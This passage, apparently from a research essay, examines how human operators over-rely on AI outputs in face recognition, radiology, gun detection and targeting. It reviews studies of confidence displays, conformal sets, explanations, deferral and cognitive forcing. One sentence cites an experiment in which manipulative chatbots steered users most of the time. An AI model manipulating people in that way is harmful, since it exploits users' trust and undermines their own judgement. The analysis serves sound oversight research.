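The system helped most when people had the least time. But eight extra seconds raised their final accuracy by only about two percentage points, and even with ten seconds they made more than twice as many errors as the system did alone.

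The system was wrong on two pairs at each speed. On those pairs, seeing its answer cut participants' accuracy by 44% of its earlier level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. In 138 of 774 such trials, participants abandoned a right answer for the system's wrong one. These figures imply that their accuracy on those pairs fell from about 45% to about 27%. Participants therefore accepted roughly 73% of the system's wrong answers, compared with about 83% of its right ones, so their approval was very weak evidence that an answer was correct. Even without the system, though, they would have misjudged more than half of the pairs it got wrong, partly because the researchers had made it err on the pairs that were hardest for a real algorithm.

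It is less clear that hurrying people makes them accept more errors. The differences between the three speeds were not statistically significant, but two errors per speed are too few to rule out an effect. Hua and colleagues had run an earlier version of the experiment with different faces, and its results were in the same direction but not significant, despite a large sample. They think participants found those faces too easy. If they are right, time pressure matters mainly when the comparison is hard.

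Participants also could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, though real operators usually can, so the experiment may underestimate how much checking can help. Still, a forced delay of a few seconds would probably do little to help operators who can't tell the faces apart.

### When errors become rare

Operators of accurate software get little practice at catching its errors and have good reason not to expect any. Research on visual search shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar gap among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often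 Don't Find It* (2013). The radiologists missed 30% of cancers that the researchers had added to their ordinary screening work, compared with 12% in a session where half of the cases showed cancer.

Neither experiment involved AI. When a person checks an AI system, the rare item is the wrong output, and the same thing could happen without any laziness. To make as few errors as possible, an operator should overrule an output only when the evidence against it is strong enough to outweigh the odds that it is right, (1 − *p*)/*p*. These odds rise as the software improves. If the usual bell curves apply, the share of wrong outputs that such an operator catches is

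1 − *q* = Φ(*d′*/2 − ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d′*)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For an operator with a *d′* of 2, which is fairly good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, 1,000 outputs would turn out as follows:

| Wrong outputs | Share the operator catches | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
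| 100 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |

Better software still reduces the number of wrong outputs that get through, from 79 to 9. But the operator stops only one in ten of the better software's errors, so an institution that tested its operators on the worse software would greatly overestimate the share of errors they would catch.

The same operator would do more good by treating the acceptance of a wrong output as ten times as bad as the refusal of a right one. The operator should then catch about 44% of the errors in the last row, or four of the ten, but would also refuse about 16 right outputs. A police force or hospital that wants this protection has to accept about four mistaken refusals for every error its staff catch, and must not treat those refusals as poor work.

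### The effort of saying no

Accepting an AI's output often takes one click, while rejecting it can mean writing a report or starting a new enquiry. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how such extra work affected 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, but that the researchers had written. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to find and enter the right one.

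People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. But the extra work also discouraged people from rejecting correct suggestions, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with it (68% against 66%). The effort seems to have made people want more evidence before rejecting a suggestion, rather than making them worse at the task. That would be harmless if both kinds of error were equally serious, but it does more harm than good where wrongly accepting a suggestion leads to an arrest or a strike.

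The type of error made a bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. More effort may not help much with such errors. Fargo's detectives, for example, could not have learned which photo had gone into the search by studying Angela Lipps's face for longer.

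Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. The bonus was only £0.75, so this is weak evidence about how pay or career incentives affect professionals, but it fits the view that many participants were already trying. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. This may not hold for accurate software, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the scores were wrong, so rejecting suggestions was a good strategy.

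### Who gets the blame

Radiologists who overrule an AI flag and turn out to be wrong leave a record that a patient's lawyer can use. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. With no mention of AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

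When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said people also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted an AI if they knew it made mistakes.

How radiologists work with AI also affects how jurors judge their mistakes. In a follow-up study, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people judged a radiologist's care. In both versions of the case, the radiologist wrongly dismissed an AI's correct flag and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist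 had read it both before and after seeing the result.

The opposite mistake, following a false flag, carries much less risk for the radiologist. The patient goes for further tests and bears most of the harm, in worry and discomfort. If the radiologist correctly dismisses a false flag, the patient never learns that they avoided this. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, summed up the incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you".

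Jurors punish only some disagreements with an AI, however. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the United States and Germany to rate, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable a doctor's decision was after a cancer patient had come to harm following chemotherapy. Rejecting the AI's advice lowered the rating only when the AI had recommended the standard dose, as in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings.

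This makes the AI's influence look smaller than it was, because a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives unusual treatment. Sorting the American ratings by the dose the patient received separates the two:

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added about 0.4 points for either dose. The German results were less consistent. The experiment also concerned treatment advice, and a jury might react differently to a missed finding on a scan. In all of these experiments, people read short descriptions rather than attending a trial with expert witnesses, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. But fear of a lawsuit can still affect what radiologists do, even if they misjudge the risk.

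The legal risk is different for police. Someone wrongly arrested can sue, while a detective who drops a weak match is unlikely to end up in court for it. The risk of a lawsuit should make detectives more careful, but it did not prevent the known wrongful arrests. Detectives face pressure to solve the case from the start, whereas a lawsuit may come years later, and the city often pays for it.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

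Sometimes the operator makes the right decision but it doesn't change the outcome. On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside the school after football practice. Omnilert, software that searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him as possibly armed when he was holding a bag of Doritos.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

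| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

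The reviewers needed about two minutes to reach the right answer, and they had had plenty of chances to practise. The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. Alerts that needed no action were routine for these reviewers, which is the opposite of the rare-error problem.

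The principal acted on the alert without noticing that it had been cancelled. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the text message on a phone, watched the video and zoomed in on Allen's hand, which the inspector general found could cause someone to overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

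Under the district's rules, the principal received alerts only for information, and the safety office decided whether to call the police. But anyone who got an alert could call them, even after it had been cancelled in the software. By the time officers arrived, a possible gun in a camera image had become a report of a person with a weapon, much as face matches come to be treated as more certain by the time police seek a warrant. A principal would also face far worse consequences for ignoring a real gun than for reporting a false alarm, though nothing public shows that this influenced the decision.

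Omnilert told CNN that "the process functioned as intended". The district promised more training, and the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts. In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the complaint alleges that the software reported 90% confidence and that Omnilert's human reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it without noticing the mistake. If so, police came with guns drawn after one human check had missed the error and another had caught it.

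### Oversight as a licence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argued that such policies can do harm even when everyone means well. They assume that overseers can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that the evidence mostly suggests they can't. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool that would otherwise be unacceptable, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

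*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this shift of blame to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The paper's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

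The crumple zone idea fits some of the cases better than others. The Patriot crew had about a minute to act on a classification they could hardly check, so blaming them alone would have hidden the Army's choices about training and equipment. Scott O'Connell, the investigator in Robert Dillon's case, had more than seven months and, if the complaint is accurate, strong evidence that Dillon was innocent, so blaming him would not make him a crumple zone. In Baltimore County, the principal made the decisive call, but the lawsuit also names the company and the school board.

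Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, but is more hopeful about armed forces, which can train their operators and test them under pressure. Kahn notes that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls while a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. This arrangement works because the Navy can see how every launch turns out, so it is a weaker model for choosing targets, where people may never find out whether the identification was right.

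### Human checks that work

Green's evidence does not show that every human check fails. West Fargo's detectives declined to charge Lipps, and radiologists in the PRAIM study rejected more than half of the AI's alerts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that experiments that showed automation bias often used online workers who had no stake in the task. In all four of the studies it reviewed that found no such bias, experts did tasks that matched their own work. When other studies of experts doing familiar tasks did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker. But there are few such studies, and many of Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they too were experts reading mammograms.

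Expertise helps, but an institution should test its own operators on realistic cases with known errors. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on an AI system. The drills could also keep staff in practice at catching errors they would otherwise see only a few times a year.

Operators also need to be able to reject an identification without giving more justification than they would for accepting it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that someone who understands nothing about an output can satisfy a rule that requires only approval. Lumbroso proposes recording, for each important decision, what would have changed it. A detective might write, for example, that phone records placing the suspect in another state would have ended the case, and a supervisor could then ask whether anyone had looked for them. Lumbroso illustrates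 the idea with software projects but reports no controlled test, and a hurried operator could still copy the same sentence into every file.

Finally, a refusal has to stop the action. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works, and then win approval through a public process, before using the tool. The students in Baltimore County want something similar. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they are asking a court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection or comparable systems until there are adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

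## Showing operators how uncertain the system is

Operators rarely have time to check every output closely, so they would benefit from knowing which ones are most likely to be wrong. If the software shows low confidence for one mammogram and high confidence for the next, a radiologist can spend longer on the first. This need not increase the operator's workload, and the operator can still rely on the outputs that are probably right.

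Showing uncertainty works only if the confidence figures are calibrated, or at least tend to be lower when the system is wrong. Operators also have to understand the figures, which is difficult with a similarity score because it is not a probability. And enough of the errors have to fall among the low-confidence cases, because those are the ones operators will check.

### Errors the system is sure about

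Suppose that 50 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that operators who see no confidence figures catch 30% of the errors, or 15. Once they see the figures, they study the low-confidence outputs and wave most of the others through. They now catch 60% of the low-confidence errors but only 5% of the high-confidence ones. With these invented rates, the result depends on where the errors are:

| Low-confidence errors | High-confidence errors | Caught without figures | Caught with figures |
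|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 15 | 18 + 1 = 19 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

Showing operators the confidence figures helps only if at least 23 of the 50 errors have low confidence. Calibration does not guarantee this. A calibrated system that gives 900 outputs a confidence of 98% will get about 18 wrong, and the figure can't help an operator find those 18. No score can reveal a mistake about which picture went into the search, as in Fargo.

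A high score can make a wrong output more persuasive. In the Stewart and Kukucka experiment, even randomly assigned scores made faces seem more alike. The "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case may have had a similar effect on the investigator.

### Similarity scores on face matches

Mueller and colleagues tested whether people use a similarity score differently from a plain yes or no. Londoners recruited online judged 160 pairs of faces, first unaided and then with the output of a real face recognition system. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, rescaled so that the threshold for a match was 0.5, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Only 16 pairs showed different people, to reflect the rarity of impostors in real identity checks, and participants knew that about 10% would be mismatches.

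The two groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, and the system improved their *d′* by about the same amount. But people who saw only yes or no were more inclined to answer "match", so they missed more mismatches. This bias appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected even the judgements people made before they saw the system's answer.

Participants who saw the scores became much more confident when the score was far from the threshold, but their confidence changed little when it was close. Those who saw only a yes or no answer shifted their confidence by about the same amount for every pair, which left them overconfident on the pairs that were hardest for the system.

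The participants who saw scores therefore used them sensibly. But the system made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment can't show whether a score helps anyone catch a wrong match. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so some of the difference in results may have come from differences between the participants rather than from the display.

In *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), the system was wrong on about 7% of pairs. In one of the three experiments, 75 people judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs they saw only "match" or "mismatch", and for the other half they also saw a similarity percentage. The percentage raised their accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points, all of it on pairs the system had got right. On the 12 pairs it had got wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage,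 though the difference was within the margin of error. They also felt more certain of their answers.

This result is discouraging because the wrong outputs had scores close to the cut-off, so people could have used the scores to see which cases were doubtful. They may not have known how to read them. The cut-off was a similarity of 60%, so a "match" at 62% was close to a toss-up, but anyone who assumed a cut-off of 50% would have thought it fairly clear. Kokje and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people become more confident in a verdict when they see a score next to it, but weigh the score when they see it alone. Carragher and Hancock had also found no extra benefit from adding a score to a verdict.

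Telling people the system's overall accuracy did not help much either. In another of the experiments, 94 participants heard that the system was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy, although the system was always the same. The participants' own accuracy did not differ significantly between the three versions. In the remaining experiment, 78 people saw blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Rarer mismatches made them more inclined to say "match" but did not clearly change their accuracy. However, the 10% and 5% blocks contained only four and two mismatches, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

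### Confidence in numbers and in words

Even a well-calibrated probability that people understand may not improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first and then chose between their own prediction and an AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence, stated as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

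When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the figure chose its prediction more often than those who didn't. Yet their final answers were no more accurate. Knowing when to doubt the AI helped them little because the cases it was unsure about were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence.

The remedy therefore also requires an operator who can do better than the system on the doubtful cases. An officer who looks again at a grainy image has the same poor picture as the software, but a radiologist who can compare a doubtful scan with last year's may have an advantage.

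Language models can express doubt in words, and people respond strongly to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
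| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, hedges such as "maybe" led nearly everyone to disregard the answer. That is an overreaction if hedged answers are right 60% of the time and the person has no better source. People relied on answers introduced with an unhedged "I would answer" more often than on those with "I'm pretty sure", so they will trust a model more if its answers express no doubt than if they express a little. A developer who wanted a model's wording to convey its confidence accurately would have to test how people interpret each phrase.

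Warnings about the system as a whole are less informative. The standard warning on Detroit's report form may stop a detective from treating a lead as proof, but it can't show which leads are weakest. More specific warnings can also fail, as they reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. If those reports are right, the operators knew which information was doubtful but had too little time or reason to check it.

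### Sets of possible answers

A system can give a set of answers that probably includes the right one, instead of one answer with a score. A large set indicates that the system is uncertain. A method called conformal prediction builds these sets so that they include the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage.

Suppose that a hospital wants sets that include the right diagnosis for 90% of chest X-rays. It could build them as follows:

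1. Run the classifier on 19 X-rays whose diagnoses are known and which played no part in its training. Score each one as 1 minus the share the classifier gave to the right diagnosis, so that a high score means a bad miss.
2. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest and take the 18th as the cut-off. Say it is 0.75.
3. For each new X-ray, list every diagnosis that scores below 0.75, which means every diagnosis with a share above 25%.

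If the classifier gives a new X-ray 90% for pneumonia, 7% for fluid around the lung and 3% for no disease, the set contains only pneumonia. If the figures are 45%, 35% and 20%, the set contains both pneumonia and fluid.

If the new X-ray is of the same kind as the other 19, the score of its right diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is below the cut-off in 18 of those places, which gives the 90%. More generally, with *n* known cases and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This works even with a poor classifier, but the sets are larger. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that a stricter guarantee also produces larger sets.

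The guarantee applies only to the average, so results can still be poor on the cases that matter. If the sets include the right answer for 95% of 900 clear images and 45% of 100 blurred ones, the coverage is (855 + 45)/1,000, or 90%. The guarantee also fails when new images differ from those used to set the cut-off. In a face search, the culprit may not be in the gallery, and then no set of gallery faces can include the right answer.

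*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared these sets with fixed lists of the model's top three answers. In the main trial, 450 people named objects in photographs, identified the emotion in online comments or classified names in sentences. They were more accurate with the sets in all three tasks. On the comments, for example, they scored about 59% with the sets and 55% with the lists.

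The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, so much of the benefit came from people following the model when its confidence was high, rather than from taking extra care when it was low. On the comments, the model's top answer was right 67% of the time, and people would have done better to accept it every time.

A second experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), had less favourable results. Its 600 participants labelled images with no AI help, or with the AI's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. On ordinary images, people given the sets did no better than those given the top answer or top ten, and sometimes did worse. They did better than those groups on images with heavy blur, snow or frost added, which is encouraging for surveillance pictures. But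 the sets can become unwieldy. Of 25,000 ordinary images, 1,179 received a set of more than 100 labels.

Neither experiment tested professionals at their own work, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions about the best level of coverage from a single experiment. A set can also omit the right answer without any sign that it has. In the cancer classification tasks in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set included the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong, so a doctor choosing from the set would have been wrong in the other fifth.

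### Explanations that are cheap to check

An explanation can also reveal doubt, because a weak reason suggests that the conclusion may be weak too. But it helps an operator catch an error only if checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. A box drawn on an X-ray makes checking easier when the disease is inside it, because the doctor knows where to look. It helps much less when the software has missed something outside the box.

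In 2022, researchers asked 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to each diagnose eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical example of the proposed disease to compare with the patient's X-ray.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
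| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians did better with the box than with the example, especially for a rib fracture, which 64% diagnosed with the box and 46% with the example. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either, with no clear difference between the two. Physicians also followed both right and wrong advice more quickly when they saw a box. The confidence the AI displayed, chosen at random between 65% and 94%, had no clear effect on how confident the physicians felt. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, included advice without annotations, but all of its advice was correct.

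In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations by giving 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others received output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains from the other two formats were smaller and could have been due to chance.

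Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses were the most likely to adopt a wrong one, even though the list might seem to show uncertainty most openly. When its first suggestion was wrong, they gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

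The researchers also suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis adopted wrong ones only 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as those who saw the reasoning. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75% for the bare diagnosis), so the radiologists who saw its reasoning got better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though this restriction also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

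Explanations can make people feel surer without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose. A review of medical research, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, found that explanations were associated with more trust in four of seven imaging studies, but more trust is an improvement only if the doctors had trusted the software too little.

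For police, some of the most useful explanations would be simple facts about the search. If Fargo's detectives had received the picture used in the search, with a note that it came from a fake ID, they could have seen in seconds that the match did not involve the surveillance footage.

### When the system declines to answer

A stronger remedy is for the system to give no answer when its confidence is below a set level and to pass the case to a person, so that operators do not have to notice or interpret a score. Kokje and colleagues suggest this for face matches close to the cut-off. The person knows that the case is difficult and is not anchored by a wrong answer from the system. In targeting, a system could leave out any building whose record was too old until someone had verified it, which would be harder to ignore than a warning.

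How many cases to pass on depends on how people perform on them. Suppose, for illustration, that a system and a person working alone would make these errors in 1,000 cases:

| System's confidence | Cases | System's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 14 | 70 |
| Medium | 200 | 24 | 30 |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 30 |

If the system answers everything, it makes 14 errors on the high-confidence cases, 24 on the medium and 40 on the low, for a total of 78. If it hands the 100 low-confidence cases to a person, who makes 30 errors on them, the total falls to 68. If it also hands over the medium-confidence cases, the person has three times as much work and the total rises to 74, because the person makes 30 errors on those cases and the system makes only 24. An institution choosing the cut-off therefore has to measure how well its staff do on the cases they would receive, as well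 as looking at the system's scores.

Referring even a small share of cases to officers can create a lot of work. Kokje and colleagues note that London's Heathrow Airport handled more than 235,000 international passengers a day in July 2023. If a face recognition system referred 2% of them and each check took a minute, officers would spend about 78 hours a day on 4,700 checks. At 10%, they would need about 390 hours. These would also be the most difficult faces, so a minute might not be enough. If the queue grew too long, managers would be tempted to lower the cut-off or hurry the officers.

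People overlook rare errors when they check a system's answers, and passing them the doubtful cases reduces this problem. In the example, the system would have been wrong on 40 of the 100 low-confidence cases, so the person has good reason to look carefully. But 38 errors remain among the 900 cases the system answers, and all of them get through if nobody reviews those cases. Even if someone does, errors are again rare, and an operator with a *d′* of 2 who tried to make as few mistakes as possible would catch only about 11 of the 38.

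It can also be hard to prove that the confident answers are safe enough to go unchecked. At the usual 95% confidence level, a system that makes no errors in *n* test cases could still have an error rate as high as the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Ruling out an error rate above 5% therefore takes 59 cases without an error, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a medical imaging system that holds back claims it can't support. The system could certify a 5% limit on severe errors for COVID-19 images and for skin lesions, but not a 1% limit in any of three settings, because there were too few severe cases for even a perfect record to be enough.

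A police face search system can be set to return an empty list when no score passes a threshold. The detective then usually loses the lead, because a person can't compare the image with millions of faces. A correct match can have a weak score, so the threshold would keep some real suspects off the lists along with some innocent people, and a lookalike with a high score would still appear on them.

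## Making operators judge first or slow down

Showing operators the system's uncertainty does little about errors it makes with high confidence. Two other remedies, which people often treat as one, are meant to make operators think harder about every output. One delays the decision, for example with a waiting period, a confirmation screen or a box for written reasons. The other has the operator record a judgement before seeing the AI's conclusion.

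Making operators wait after they see the AI's output gives them more time, but they still know its answer. In Robert Dillon's case, seven and a half months passed between the match and the warrant request, and the investigator apparently never took a fresh look at the match. Operators can judge independently of the output only if they do so before seeing it.

That protection can disappear as soon as the operator sees the output and has a chance to revise. Let *a* be the chance that an operator working alone would accept a wrong identification, and *s* the chance that an operator who had rejected it switches after seeing the AI's answer. The over-reliance rate is then

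*q* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*

If *a* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.4, *q* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. An operator who, working alone, would have accepted one in ten wrong matches ends up accepting almost half of them, despite judging first.

### Cognitive forcing

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for steps that interrupt a quick decision and push people to think it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. There were six conditions:

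- no AI
- the AI's suggestion and an explanation, shown at once
- the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure
- the suggestion only if the participant clicked for it
- the suggestion after the participant had answered, with a chance to change the answer
- the suggestion after a 30-second wait

The last three were the forcing designs.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
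| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to judge first or slow down reduced over-reliance, but they still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the table implies that when its suggestion was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw it at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on the three quarters of meals where the AI was right, and raised it by 19 points on the quarter where it was wrong.

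The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from the experiment whether answering first works better than waiting. But the wait came before the suggestion, so participants could use it to make up their own minds. A confirmation screen that appears after the suggestion doesn't give operators that chance.

The paper offers mixed evidence for its well-known finding that people disliked the designs that helped them most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. However, participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

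Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% among the others. But the two groups gained almost equally on the ingredient alone (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Choosing the ingredient is closer to making an identification, so unequal benefit may be less of a concern for detectives or radiologists than the paper's summary suggests.

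### What later experiments found

More recent results give little reason to think that extra effort alone helps. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

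*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people in conversations with manipulative chatbots. Without a warning, they followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A well-timed warning cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates. The groups were small, and a chatbot's sales pitch is very different from a face match, but the result is a reason to test whether asking operators for written reasons helps before making it compulsory.

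Miller objected in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that forcing merely delays the system's recommendation. He proposed instead a tool that helps people examine the evidence and never recommends an answer. Benk and Miller later tested this idea with word puzzles, and people using such a tool applied about the same standard of evidence as without AI. But they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle and were no more accurate than people who received only a recommendation, who took 28.9 seconds.

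### Unaided first reads in radiology

A radiologist can read a scan alone before the AI's marks appear. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results.

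| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a finding the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Judging first seems to have made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If judging first lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong, it reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. At that rate, judging first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output were about eight times as bad as rejecting a right one. These break-even points are rough because the experiment and the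 differences it found were small.

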